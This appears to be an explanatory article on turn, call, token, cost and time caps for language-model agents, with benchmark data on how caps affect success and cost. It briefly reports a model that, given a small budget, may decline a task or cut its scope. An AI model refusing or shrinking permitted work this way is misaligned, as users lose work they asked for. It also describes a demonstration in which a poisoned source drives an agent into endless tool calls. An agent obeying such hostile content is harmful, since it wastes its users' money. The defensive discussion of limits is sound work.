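# Step budgets and tool-call limits for language-model agents

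## How an agent's loop works and why it is capped

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to run commands, open files or search the web. It reads each result before choosing its next action. The model only produces text, so a program called the harness (or scaffold) executes the commands it writes and returns the results. Nobody knows beforehand how many rounds a task will take; it may be three or three hundred. Most harnesses therefore let a developer limit the number of rounds, the number of tool calls, or the money or time a run uses. These limits affect how often an agent succeeds and, if the agent is told about them, how it approaches the task.

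### One run from start to finish

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the AI company's documentation for its agent-building toolkit, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for a file named auth.ts. The harness sends the model this request along with some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model first calls a tool to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and appends the result, three failures, to the conversation. Given the updated conversation, the model calls for the contents of auth.ts and its test file, which the harness also appends. In its third output, the model calls tools to edit auth.ts and rerun the tests, which now all pass. The model then writes a short message reporting the fix and calls no tool. This harness treats an output without a tool call as the finish action, so the loop stops and the user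 gets the message. Other harnesses give the model an explicit "submit" command for the same purpose.

That run took four turns and five tool calls. A turn, or step, is one pass through the loop, made up of one model output, the tool calls it makes, and their results. A tool call is one use of one tool, and a turn may include several, as the second and third turns did here. Companies use these terms differently. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes OpenAI's coding agent, uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to a separate toolkit, likewise equates one complete run with one turn of the conversation, although the toolkit's `maxTurns` setting limits passes through the loop, as turn caps nearly always do.

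A hard cap is a limit that the harness enforces by ending the run or withdrawing the tools when the count reaches it. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the run is truncated. A hard cap of two turns would have truncated the auth.ts run after the model had read the files but before it had changed anything.

A developer can set a cap in the harness without mentioning it in the prompt. The model cannot pace itself against an unannounced cap, because its input on the third turn is the same whether the cap is four turns or four hundred. An announced budget is a limit stated to the agent, often with a running count of what is left. The harness may back this budget with a hard cap, or the budget may be only a request.

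### Why long runs are expensive

On each turn the model has to read the whole conversation so far, and the conversation keeps growing. Suppose that every turn adds the same amount of text, one unit. The model reads one unit on the first turn, two on the second, and T units on turn T. The reading cost of the whole run is

1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2.

A model processes 210 units over a run of 20 turns and 820 over a run of 40, almost four times as much for twice the length. The second half of the 40-turn run accounts for 610 of those units, so stopping at the midpoint saves about three quarters of the reading. Bolin confirms that the data Codex sends over a conversation grows quadratically, though caching reduces the computation needed for rereading. The growth is also limited because a model can take in only so much text at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with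 a shorter version and continues.

In practice, turns vary in size. According to figures from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, the first turn of a session costs roughly a tenth of a cent and the hundredth about 50 cents. The security news outlet SC Media quoted these figures in September 2026. They imply a 500-fold rise, where the formula above would give a 100-fold one. The difference could arise if the opening prompt is short and each later turn adds about five times as much text, which is plausible for an agent whose tools return files and web pages. If the cost per turn rises linearly between OWASP's two figures, the hundred turns cost about $25 in total. A check on individual requests would miss the problem because no single turn looks alarming.

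### Other reasons for a cap

Some runs would never end by themselves, because an agent can repeat a failing command indefinitely or keep working at a task it cannot do. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError*, a reference page for the agent-building library LangGraph, describes the library's step limit as a way to prevent infinite loops. *Setting limits*, from the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing framework Inspect, mentions models that carry on with no realistic prospect of success and commands that hang or take extremely long. Only a time limit can stop a hanging command, because the turn never finishes and so the turn count never rises. Inspect lets testers limit time, messages, turns, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost, in any combination.

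An outsider can also cause an endless loop on purpose. In a demonstration that SC Media reported in September 2026, the security firm Forcepoint gave a research agent a poisoned source that answered every lookup with a padded list of further topics to investigate. An agent with no call budget and no limit on recursion made 500 tool calls, at a simulated cost of $10. Another agent, with both limits and a "circuit breaker" that stops a run when its tasks multiply too fast, made one call and spent $0.02.

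Forcepoint chose the ceiling of 500 calls and the price of two cents per call for its demonstration, simulated the lookups, and had not seen an attack of this kind in the real world. The comparison also covers only spending, and an agent that stops after one call may not have done its research. Still, the demonstration shows that an agent following its instructions has no reason to stop if each result gives it a reason to make another call.

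A cap also protects other users of shared machines, because an agent stuck in a loop takes up capacity they are waiting for. GitHub gives a similar reason for the rate limits on its coding assistant Copilot, which it says are partly meant to stop any user or group from monopolising the service, although those limits apply to a user's requests over time rather than to a single run.

Testers also set caps because results obtained under different limits are hard to compare. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create*, a manual page for a third-party tool that runs coding agents, describes a tool that by default gives a fast model more turns than a slow one in the same time window, and gives more turns to tasks it rates as complex. That may be sensible in daily use, but in a test two models would face different caps, so the tool lets the tester set one number for all of them.

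Much of the research on agent limits relies on two benchmarks, SWE-bench and BrowseComp. SWE-bench gives an agent the code of a real software project and the text of an issue someone reported in it. The agent has to fix the code so that it passes the project's tests. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but take persistent web searching to find. When a run hits its cap, a coding agent's edits so far are already in the files, but a search agent has nothing to hand in unless it has written an answer.

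### What happens when a run reaches the cap

The harshest rule is to stop the run and return nothing. OpenAI's toolkit comes close to this by default. According to its documentation, the harness raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception when a run goes over its limit. In a post on the company's developer forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, one user complained that they could recover neither the final output nor the last tool result, though some of the work appeared to be complete. This is a single report, and the problem may have come from how the user built the program. Developers can add a handler that returns a message instead of the error. In OpenAI's example, the message contains an apology for not finishing and a request to narrow the task. The developer writes this text in advance, so it includes nothing the agent found.

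A second possibility is to submit the current work as it stands. This is easy for a coding agent, because the edited files already exist. In other settings, the developer has to plan for it. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps. The developer's program can check this counter, then stop and return what it has accumulated before the limit triggers an error.

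The harness can also force one last answer by withdrawing the tools and prompting the model to respond from whatever the conversation already contains. This suits search agents, which would otherwise return no answer. It requires one more model output, and the answer may be a guess.

A cap can work as a checkpoint from which a developer resumes the run. When a run in Anthropic's toolkit hits its turn limit, the error message includes a session identifier. Anthropic notes that a developer can use it to resume with the full context restored, including the files read and the actions taken. OpenAI classes a turn limit as a failure, unlike a request for human approval, which it treats as a pause from which the same run should continue.

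The choice among these rules can change a measured success rate even when the model stays the same. In the auth.ts run with a hard cap of three turns, the agent has repaired the file and all the tests pass after the third turn, but it has no turn left to report this. According to Anthropic, such a run ends in an error with no final response. A tester who accepts only runs that finished normally would record a failure, while one who runs the tests on the resulting files would record a success.

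In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 such tasks with a cap of 40 turns. It finishes 50 with a correct repair and 20 with a wrong one, and the other 30 runs hit the cap. Of those 30, ten already have a correct repair in the files, and eight more would get there with another 20 turns. If the harness discards the work from truncated runs, the agent scores 50%. If it submits that work, the score is 60%. With 20 extra turns the score reaches 68%, provided that the agent does not spoil any of the ten finished repairs. These choices change the score by up to 18 points, which would look like a large difference between two models. Inspect scores the runs that hit a limit, though UK AISI notes that they nearly always count as incorrect.

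### Settings in current tools

Widely used tools have quite different defaults. The figures below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, Microsoft's *AI settings reference* for Visual Studio Code, and LangChain's LangGraph manual.

| Tool | Setting | What it limits | Default | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK (Anthropic) | `max_turns` | Turns, including the closing message | No limit | September 2026 |
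| Claude Agent SDK (Anthropic) | `max_budget_usd` | Dollars spent | No limit | September 2026 |
| Agents SDK for JavaScript (OpenAI) | `maxTurns` | Turns | 10 | May 2026 |
| Visual Studio Code (Microsoft) | `chat.agent.maxRequests` | Requests that the agent makes | 25 | August 2026 |
| LangGraph for JavaScript (LangChain) | `recursionLimit` | Super-steps | 25 | November 2026 |

The two defaults of 25 are not equivalent. LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of operations, and its limit counts super-steps, which are rounds of operations that run in parallel. In the usual layout, the model's output takes one super-step and the tools take another, so a limit of 25 allows twelve turns with tool calls, followed by a final message.

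Anthropic leaves both of its limits off, which it considers fine for well-defined tasks. However, it recommends a budget for agents in production and warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. Spending can also slightly exceed the dollar cap, because the harness can count the cost of a response only after the response arrives. The excess can include the cost of that response, plus whatever any subagents (helper agents that the main agent has started) spend before they stop.

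### Anthropic's task budgets

All the settings in the table belong to the harness, and a developer can use any of them without telling the model. Anthropic's task budgets, a beta feature dated March 2026, instead show the model how much of its budget remains. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer specifies a number of tokens for the entire loop, and Anthropic's servers insert into the conversation a countdown that only the model can see. The count covers the model's thinking, tool calls, tool results and final text. The countdown is meant to help the model pace itself and finish in an orderly way, for example by summarising its findings, whereas a hard cap might cut it off in the middle of an action.

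The budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it when stopping an action partway would do more harm than completing it. The enforced limit is a different setting, `max_tokens`, which applies to each request. An agent's loop may consist of many requests, so `max_tokens` does not cap the total for the run.

The countdown counts each piece of text once, even if the text is resent on later turns. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens audits a code repository in three turns. It generates 5,000 tokens on the first turn. On the second turn it receives a tool result of 2,800 tokens and generates 4,000, and on the third it receives a result of 1,200 tokens and writes a report of 6,000. The budget falls by 19,000 tokens, to 81,000. The developer's program sends about 20,820 tokens of input over the same turns, because it resends the history with every request. The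 two totals are close after three turns, but in a longer run the resent history grows with the square of the number of turns and the budget count does not. If a developer resends the full history and also manually lowers the stated remaining budget, the countdown will fall too fast and the model will wrap up early.

A budget that is plainly too small can change what the agent does from the start. Anthropic sets the minimum at 20,000 tokens and warns that a model given that much for several hours of coding may decline the task, cut its scope sharply, or stop early with a partial result. A cap the model isn't told about could not have this effect. Anthropic recommends running a representative set of tasks without a budget, recording how many tokens each one uses, and starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of those counts.

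## What a budget counts: turns, calls, tokens, money or time

A developer can limit an agent by turns, tool calls, tokens, money or time. A money cap covers charges for tokens and any paid tools, while a time limit applies to the run's elapsed time. All five quantities rise as a run goes on, but at different rates, and an agent can often use less of one by using more of another.

### Two agents under one ten-turn cap

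Suppose a harness allows 10 turns of tool use and then requires an answer. An agent that makes one search per turn can run 10 searches, and an agent that makes three per turn can run 30.

The two agents' models also read different amounts of text. If every search adds one unit of text to the conversation, the first agent's model reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, and the second's reads 3 + 6 + … + 30 = 165. If a cap of 30 calls replaces the turn cap, the second agent still stops after ten turns, but the first can continue for thirty. Its model then reads 465 units, almost three times as many as the second's, for the same 30 searches.

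In general, N calls made k at a time take N/k turns, and the reading cost is

k(1 + 2 + … + N/k) = N(N/k + 1)/2.

In a long run, tripling k therefore cuts the reading to roughly a third. But the agent has to choose its second and third queries before it has seen the result of the first, so batching suits independent lookups better than a chain in which each search depends on the last.

*CHART* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train search agents, compared two agents trained from the same model and allowed 25 searches per question. The first could make one search on each of 25 turns, and the second could make up to five on each of five turns. On 150 test questions, they ran almost the same number of searches, 10.9 and 10.5 on average. The first agent took 10.9 turns and its model read 67,000 tokens, while the second took 2.5 turns and its model read 26,500. A cap of five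 turns would have cut off many of the first agent's runs and none of the second's.

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, tested a setup close to the ten-turn example, using OpenAI's GPT-5 on the first 100 BrowseComp questions. Before every turn, their harness added a message prescribing how many calls to make. When the harness forced an answer at ten turns, the agent answered 44% of the questions correctly with one call per turn, 48% with three and 56% with eight. With a limit of 100 turns, the figures were 66%, 68% and 63%, so the extra calls helped mainly when turns were scarce. Each percentage point is a single question, and only the 12-point gap under the ten-turn limit is large enough to deserve much weight.

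The savings in money and time were clearer. With one call per turn, the agent reached 66%, cost $102.50 for the hundred questions and took 1,523 seconds per question. With three calls per turn, it reached 68%, cost $65.70 and took 904 seconds per question.

### What each cap leaves free to grow

| Cap on | What can still grow |
|---|---|
| Turns | Calls per turn, the size of each result, the length of the model's thinking |
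| Calls | The size of each result, the thinking between calls |
| Tokens | Tool fees, waiting time |
| Money | Waiting time, calls to tools that charge nothing |
| Time | Spending, if the agent makes many calls at once or starts helper agents |

The same action can be small in one unit and large in another. For example, a coding agent may run a test suite that takes an hour and prints one line saying that everything passed. The run uses one turn, one call and a few dozen tokens, so it would use up much of a budget only if the budget counted time.

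Token budgets also differ in whether they count text again each time the agent rereads it. Anthropic's task budgets count it only once. The two agents that Zhang and colleagues trained ran about the same number of searches and wrote about the same amount, so if their search results were of similar length, they would have used nearly the same number of tokens under such a budget. Under a budget that counted rereading, one would have used two and a half times as many input tokens as the other.

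### Internal and external budgets

The resources discussed so far are all used to run the agent. An agent that buys goods or books flights also spends its user's resources, and a limit on computation does little to restrain that spending. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates internal budgets from external ones. An internal budget covers the model's computation, mainly the tokens it uses. An external budget covers the resources that the agent's actions commit in its environment, such as money, time or stock.

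One example of a task with external budgets is a simulated warehouse. The agent runs a consumer-electronics distributor that orders from manufacturers, ships the goods to its own warehouse and supplies five retailers. The demand figures come from 22 weeks of sales at a real American company. The agent starts with $500,000 and no stock, and each turn covers two weeks. It has three budgets: total spending in dollars, time in weeks, and storage in item-weeks. An item-week is one item stored for one week, so keeping 1,000 docking stations for three weeks uses 3,000 item-weeks.

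An agent can trade these resources for one another, as a business does. Goods take about 32 days to arrive by sea and 6 by air, so an agent can save time by paying for air freight. Ordering three times a manufacturer's minimum quantity earns a 15% discount but fills more of the warehouse. A loan provides cash immediately but must be repaid later with interest.

A turn cap limits only one of the three, the number of weeks. The paper gives the length of a run as 12 turns (24 weeks) in its main text and 11 turns (22 weeks) in its appendix. Under either cap, the agent could still commit most of its cash on the first turn, in an output that costs a few cents to generate. A developer who wants to prevent this has to limit the agent's spending directly.

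The two kinds of budget overlap. The paper counts tool calls as one kind in some places and the other kind elsewhere, which is reasonable, since a call gives the model more text to process and may also use resources outside the model. The warehouse simplifies real trade-offs by treating its three budgets as separate hard limits. A plan that exceeds the storage budget fails even if it has plenty of money left, whereas a real firm might rent more space. Lin and colleagues leave exchanges between budgets to future work.

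### Putting tokens and calls into one price

Money offers a common unit for costs that someone charges for. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a study of search agents led from Google, define the unified cost of answering a question x with an agent π as

C(x; π) = c_token(x; π) + Σᵢ cᵢ(x; π) · Pᵢ.

The first term is what the model's provider charges for tokens, with separate prices for new input, reused input and output. In the second term, cᵢ is the number of calls the agent makes to tool i and Pᵢ is the price of one call. The formula gives the total cost of a run and is calculated after the run ends. The budget is separate and sets the maximum number of calls the agent may make to each tool.

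Liu and colleagues priced every search and every page visit at a tenth of a cent. In one of their tests, an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.24 searches and 1.36 page visits per BrowseComp question, at a unified cost of 9.9 cents. The calls account for about 1.6 cents of that, and tokens for the other 8.3, more than four fifths of the total. A cap on calls therefore limits the call fees directly but the larger token cost only indirectly, by limiting how often new text arrives. If each call cost ten cents, call fees would be the larger part of the total.

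### When one call returns a line and another returns a book

Liu and colleagues nevertheless chose to cap calls, citing relevance, consistency and practicability. These reasons are not equally strong when results vary in size. One of the agent's tools runs a web search and returns short snippets with links, while the other fetches a whole page, which the harness cuts at 150,000 characters. That is about 25,000 English words, or 37,500 tokens at the usual four characters per token. A page of that length and a page with one line of text each count as one visit.

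The study considers tool calls more relevant than tokens because they more directly limit how much an agent can learn from outside. This is convincing for a search agent that has to look in many places, since a long passage of thinking uses tokens without adding any outside information. But a cap on calls limits only how many times the agent looks, and the amount it sees each time can vary a thousandfold. The study partly addresses this by setting separate budgets for searches and page visits. Its harness also keeps only the latest tool results, so the model does not reread a very long page on every later turn. In a harness that keeps everything, a book fetched on the second turn adds to the input tokens of every turn after it.

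Consistency here means following earlier studies, which also counted calls. A shared unit makes results easier to compare if everyone counts the same way. In this study, a single search call can carry a list of queries, and under the prompt's rules each query uses one unit of budget. Five queries sent together use five units here but would use one in a harness that counts calls. So "a budget of 100 calls" may allow quite different amounts of searching in two different papers.

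The practical objection to token budgets is that nobody can set an accurate one in advance for a task with many steps. This objection is strongest when a call might return either a line or a whole book, since neither the developer nor the agent knows how long a page is before opening it. But the same uncertainty means that a call cap controls spending only loosely. The objection is also weaker for repeated work, because a developer who has already run several hundred similar tasks can look up how many tokens they used. Anthropic recommends setting its task budgets this way.

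Calls are a sensible unit for studying how widely an agent searches, but limiting them is a poor way to guarantee what a run will cost. Liu and colleagues did not try to limit tokens, calls and delay together, though they acknowledge that real systems would need to.

### How well turns predict the cost of coding agents

How much the line-and-book problem matters depends on how often an agent encounters a book. Kumar and Pandey (2026) examined this for coding agents in *TurnCost*, using 600 published runs, 150 from each combination of two harnesses (OpenHands and SWE-agent) and two openly available models (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and MiniMax-M2.5). For every turn, they reconstructed what the harness had sent to the model and calculated its price.

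Most tool results were short. The median was between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the combination, and nine in ten results were under about 1,300. The largest had 33,494 tokens, but only about 1% of results were on that scale. Kumar and Pandey attribute the short results to the design of the tools, which show a region of a file or the outcome of one test, whereas an ordinary command might print everything.

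Runs differed far more in length. Kumar and Pandey fitted the logarithm of a run's cost to the logarithm of its number of turns, which alone accounted for 84% of the variation. The average size of a run's tool results, used in the same way, accounted for 4%. Cost rose with the number of turns to the power 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. This is less than the factor of nearly four that the simple formula for rereading suggests, because rereading is cheap and makes up only part of the bill.

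Caching makes repeated input cheap. Providers can store the processed form of text a model has recently read and charge much less when the same text is sent again. Kumar and Pandey assumed a tenth of the normal price. Under near-ideal conditions, 98.6% of the input came from the cache, and a calculation that charged full price for all input overstated the cost by a factor of about 7.1. A dollar cap based on that calculation would stop the agent after about a seventh of the intended spending. The factor falls to 4.0 at 90% caching efficiency and 1.45 at 50%.

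The 4% figure understates how much the size of tool results matters, partly because the longest runs in this collection happened to have the smallest results. When Kumar and Pandey added size to a model that already included the number of turns, the explained variation in cost rose from 84% to 94.5%. Tool results also made up between 66% and 74% of the text that accumulated over a run. Shrinking all of them to a twentieth of their length would have saved between 48% and 60% of the money, if the shrinking itself were free. The number of turns therefore explains most of the difference in cost between runs, even though tool results account for much of the money spent in a typical run.

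The link between turns and cost is also partly true by construction, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. Kumar and Pandey do not claim that removing turns would save the predicted amount or leave the success rate unchanged. The people who assembled the collection had left out every run that reached its iteration limit, and those runs matter most to anyone setting a cap. For example, an agent that rereads an enormous log until it is cut off would be missing from the data. The study also covers no proprietary models. Within those limits, it supports using a turn cap as a rough spending cap for coding agents that make short calls. It gives much less support for doing so with agents that fetch whole web pages or make eight calls at once.

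### Turn limits and clock deadlines

Units also differ in how easily a model can keep track of them. A model can count the turns so far from the messages in the conversation, but it cannot see elapsed time unless the harness adds it.

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, compared the two kinds of limit in simulated job negotiations. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest played a hiring manager and a candidate negotiating seven issues, such as salary, location and starting date. Each side had a private table of points for the possible terms and could walk away to another offer. The agents used no tools, so a turn here is one message.

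With each limit from 5 to 9 turns, the agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. In the rest, one side chose its other offer. Clock deadlines gave very different results. Each message used up the time it would take to speak at 150 words a minute. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each entry in this table.

| Deadline | Deals when agents learned the limit only at the start | Deals when every message showed the time left |
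|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

Across all three deadlines, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. Agents without a countdown exchanged 6.7 messages on average before the end, well within the range that had been enough for a deal under turn limits, so a lack of room to negotiate does not seem to explain their low rate.

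Sehgal and colleagues warn, however, that the comparison is a "diagnostic contrast rather than a matched counterfactual". A turn limit removes the need to estimate elapsed time, but it also means that a long message uses no more of the budget than a short one. Under a clock, an agent that writes half as much can speak about twice as often, so it must trade message length against number of messages, which a turn limit doesn't require. The experiment therefore shows that these agents could negotiate a deal in a few messages, but not how much of the difference comes from losing track of time. In a further test, a repeated reminder to act with urgency, containing no number, produced more deals than the countdown, which suggests that missing information was only part of the problem.

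The result also depends on the simulated speaking time. When the researchers removed it, both groups closed nearly all their deals at deadlines of 120 seconds or more. The countdown made a large difference only at much shorter deadlines. At 30 seconds, it raised the share of deals closed from 1% to 84%.

Models that reason at length before replying had a further difficulty, because their reasoning took real time. GPT-5 produced about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and sent only 2.5 messages per negotiation. It closed 1% of deals without a countdown and 3% with one. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before replying, closed 45% without a countdown and 72% with one. A turn cap would not have limited how long GPT-5 reasoned before each message.

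## How success depends on where the cap is set

Whatever unit a cap is measured in, raising it lets some runs succeed that would otherwise have been cut off, but it also uses more compute on the many runs that would fail at any length. To choose a cap, a developer needs to know how the success rate changes with it.

### The success curve

Let N be the number of turns a run takes when nothing cuts it short. The success curve S(b) is the probability that a run solves its task in at most b turns:

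S(b) = P(the run succeeds and N ≤ b).

If the agent isn't told about the cap, uncapped runs are enough to calculate the success rate at every cap, because the cap doesn't affect a run until the harness stops it. A run that succeeds on turn 35 would succeed under any cap of 35 or more and fail under any lower one. This doesn't hold for an announced budget, because the agent may work differently from the first turn onward.

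The curve cannot fall as b rises, since every run that succeeds within 40 turns also succeeds within 50. At very low caps it may be zero, because some tasks need a minimum number of actions. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) calculates this minimum for FrozenLake, a grid-crossing game, from the shortest path in each puzzle. At high caps the curve flattens because the remaining failures have causes other than a lack of turns, such as the agent misreading the task and submitting a wrong answer long before the limit.

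The same runs also give the average number of turns used under a cap of b. Each run takes N turns or b turns, whichever is smaller, so the average is E[min(N, b)]. Dividing this by S(b) gives the number of turns used per success.

### What the last few successes cost

In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks without a cap. It solves 30 of them in 20 turns each, 20 in 40 turns and 10 in 80 turns. It fails the other 40 after 120 turns each.

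| Cap | Tasks solved | Total turns | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 2,700 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 3,900 | 78 |
| 80 | 60 | 5,400 | 90 |
| None | 60 | 7,000 | 117 |

With a cap of 50 turns, the 30 shortest runs use 600 turns in total, the next 20 use 800, and the harness stops the other 50 after 50 turns each, for another 2,500 turns. With a cap of 80, the agent solves as many tasks as it does with no cap and uses 1,600 fewer turns.

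The cap of 50 uses the fewest turns per success, but it isn't necessarily the best choice. Raising the cap from 50 to 80 adds ten successes and 1,500 turns, or 150 turns per additional success. The average at the cap of 80 is only 90 turns per success because it includes all the successes that took fewer turns.

Suppose a success is worth the cost of v turns to the developer. The net value is then 50v − 3,900 with a cap of 50 and 60v − 5,400 with a cap of 80, so the higher cap is better if v is above 150. If v is between 78 and 150, the cap of 50 is the best of the four settings. If v is below 78, none of them is worth its cost. A developer whose agent repairs faults that would each take an engineer a day should probably choose 80, while one whose agent fixes minor style problems might choose 50 or not run the agent.

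The figure of 150 can also be calculated using only the runs still going at turn 50. Ten of these 50 runs will succeed by turn 80, so continuing a run for 30 turns gives it a one-in-five chance of success. That works out to 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 turns per success. Although four out of five of these runs fail, continuing them all is worthwhile if a success is valuable enough.

Counting turns understates the resources needed for late successes, because later turns involve more rereading. If turn t requires t units of reading, as in the simple formula for rereading, each success gained by raising the cap from 30 to 50 turns takes 2,380 units. Each success gained by raising it from 50 to 80 takes 9,825 units, about four times as much reading but only two and a half times as many turns. Caching would bring these two ratios closer together.

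A developer could also spend the money on new attempts instead of longer ones. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares an agent with repeated single queries to the same model at equal cost. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget of C pays for C/c attempts, and the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^(C/c). The better method is therefore the one with the higher −ln(1 − p)/c.

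If a single query costs one cent and succeeds 20% of the time, six queries have a 74% chance of at least one success, which is better than an agent that succeeds 60% of the time for six cents. The paper finds that an agent's chance of success grows roughly in proportion to its budget, while its cost grows faster than its number of calls, which favours repeated queries. But repeated queries need a reliable way to recognise a correct attempt, such as a test suite. They also don't help with tasks that the model can never solve in one query, which are often the tasks that call for an agent.

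### Measured curves

*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on 102 chains of questions about scientific papers. The agent had to find the papers and read values from their figures and tables, and it succeeded only if it answered every question in the chain correctly. The harness allowed 5, 10 or 15 tool calls per question, then one last chance to answer.

Success rates rose when the limit was raised from 5 to 10 calls but hardly changed when it was raised from 10 to 15. Failures caused by reaching the limit dropped sharply with the first increase and only slightly with the second. Even with ten calls, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed only 39.6% of the chains, while two human experts using the same tools completed 85.1%.

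Another benchmark rule may explain part of the plateau. If the last question in a chain requires the agent to reuse earlier evidence, the harness disables all tools for that question. Raising the cap therefore gives the agent no extra calls at the point where it struggles most. GPT-5.2 answered 87.6% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59.4% of the final ones. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the final question, success rates rose substantially. So the flat part of this curve doesn't mean the agents had no use for more calls.

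*ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated rooms and asked questions they could not answer from a single view, such as whether an object is inside a container or behind it. On each step, the agent could move, turn or handle an object. The paper tested Google's Gemini 3.1 with limits from 5 to 50 steps, in intervals of five. Accuracy rose quickly up to 15 steps and began to level off between 15 and 20. It was nearly flat after 30 and slightly lower after 40.

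The main tests used a limit of 30 steps. On one subset of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 answered 56.9% of the questions correctly under that limit, and people answered 75.3%. The human score shows that the tasks leave room for improvement, so the plateau reflects what this model can do with more steps.

*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found large gains over a wider range. It tested eleven model configurations on five tasks in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and scored the results from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched a hidden original. Between 10 and 150 steps, the configurations' overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, and their ranking changed.

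The tasks differed even more than the models:

| Task | Change in score from 10 to 150 steps |
|---|---|
| Working out where a camera stood from one picture | +15.7 to +79.2 |
| Building a room's furniture from pictures | +2.7 to +8.8 |
| Reproducing how an object's moving parts open and close | −3.0 to +6.1 |

In the camera task, the agent can use extra steps to render a view, compare it with the picture and adjust. Some of the gain may also come from runs that had not produced a camera position by step 10, since a missing answer scores zero. Either way, a cap that suits the moving-parts task could be far too low for the camera task.

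Some caps are so high that they hardly affect success. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of planning under changing constraints, allows 20 turns, but the average run takes between 4.7 and 6.2, depending on the model. With 307 runs per model, only one run in total reached the limit.

### Why a measured curve can dip

By definition, S(b) cannot fall as b rises, but measured accuracy in ESI-BENCH fell slightly when the cap was raised beyond 40 steps, possibly by chance. Hong and colleagues appear to have run the agent afresh at each limit, and a model's outputs are usually partly random, so two sets of runs can differ a little even under the same cap. If the true curve is flat, a small fall is about as likely as a small rise.

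Hong and colleagues suggest that longer exploration can itself do harm. The model may revisit the same views, collect conflicting evidence, drift away from the relevant part of the room, or delay answering after it has seen enough. All of this could happen without lowering S(b). Their prompt doesn't mention a step limit, so the agent has no reason to behave differently during the first 40 steps when the limit is 50 instead of 40, and any answer it gives by then still counts. Extra steps could lower the score only if the harness also took answers from truncated runs and those answers were worse at step 50 than at step 40.

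If a harness scores whatever work exists at turn b, the success rate can fall as b increases. A coding agent may repair a file by turn 30 and break it again by turn 40. If the harness submits the files as they stand when the cap is reached, the agent succeeds with a cap of 30 but fails with a cap of 40.

Zhao and colleagues measured such a curve by scoring checkpoints saved during completed runs. Every point comes from the same runs, so differences in luck between runs cannot explain a fall. On the task with moving parts, scores fell by up to 3.0 points after step 10, which means that some agents made their work worse.

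Scoring long runs at several checkpoints takes less compute than running the agent again at each cap, because each run supplies a result for every point on the curve of success against cap. However, chance variation in those runs can shift the whole curve up or down. The method also works only if the agent isn't adjusting its pace to a stated limit, so studying announced budgets requires new runs at each one.

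### Do long runs fail anyway?

Many developers have no success curve but do have logs showing how long their successful and failed runs lasted, and the two can differ widely. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks in professional engineering software. Most tasks had a cap of 100 turns if the agent typed commands and 200 if it used a mouse, keyboard and screenshots. In five of the six task types, failed runs took 1.7 to 4.0 times as many turns as successful ones.

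Runs reached the limit most often on tasks that pass a design through several programs, even though these tasks had higher limits. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its turns in 21% of these runs, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.8 Max each did so in 79%. Only 6 of the 168 runs on these tasks succeeded.

Results like these suggest that tight caps are nearly free. The argument goes as follows:

1. Most successful runs finish early.
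2. Most runs that go on for a long time fail.
3. Turns spent on a run that fails are wasted.
4. Therefore, a cap slightly above the usual length of a successful run loses few successes and saves most of the waste.

There is evidence that successful runs are usually short and that failed runs tend to last longer. In the original tests of *SWE-agent* (2024), a coding agent, three quarters of the successful runs with GPT-4 took 18 turns or fewer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were between 12.6% and 82.5% longer than successful ones, across three coding agents and two sets of tasks. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), the agent RepairAgent averaged 40 rounds when it failed and 22 when it succeeded. Another agent, AutoCodeRover, showed little difference, perhaps because it stops once it has applied a patch and doesn't run tests that might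 lead it to continue.

The third premise holds for tasks that are either solved or not, although unfinished work can have some value in other settings. But even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. In the invented example above, successful runs take 37 turns on average and failed ones take 120, or 3.3 times as many, which is well within the range that Gao and colleagues found. Most successes come by turn 40, and four fifths of the runs that pass turn 50 fail, but a cap of 50 still loses ten of the 60 successes. The argument also needs the premise that the runs it would cut off are too unlikely to succeed to be worth continuing, and average run lengths don't establish this.

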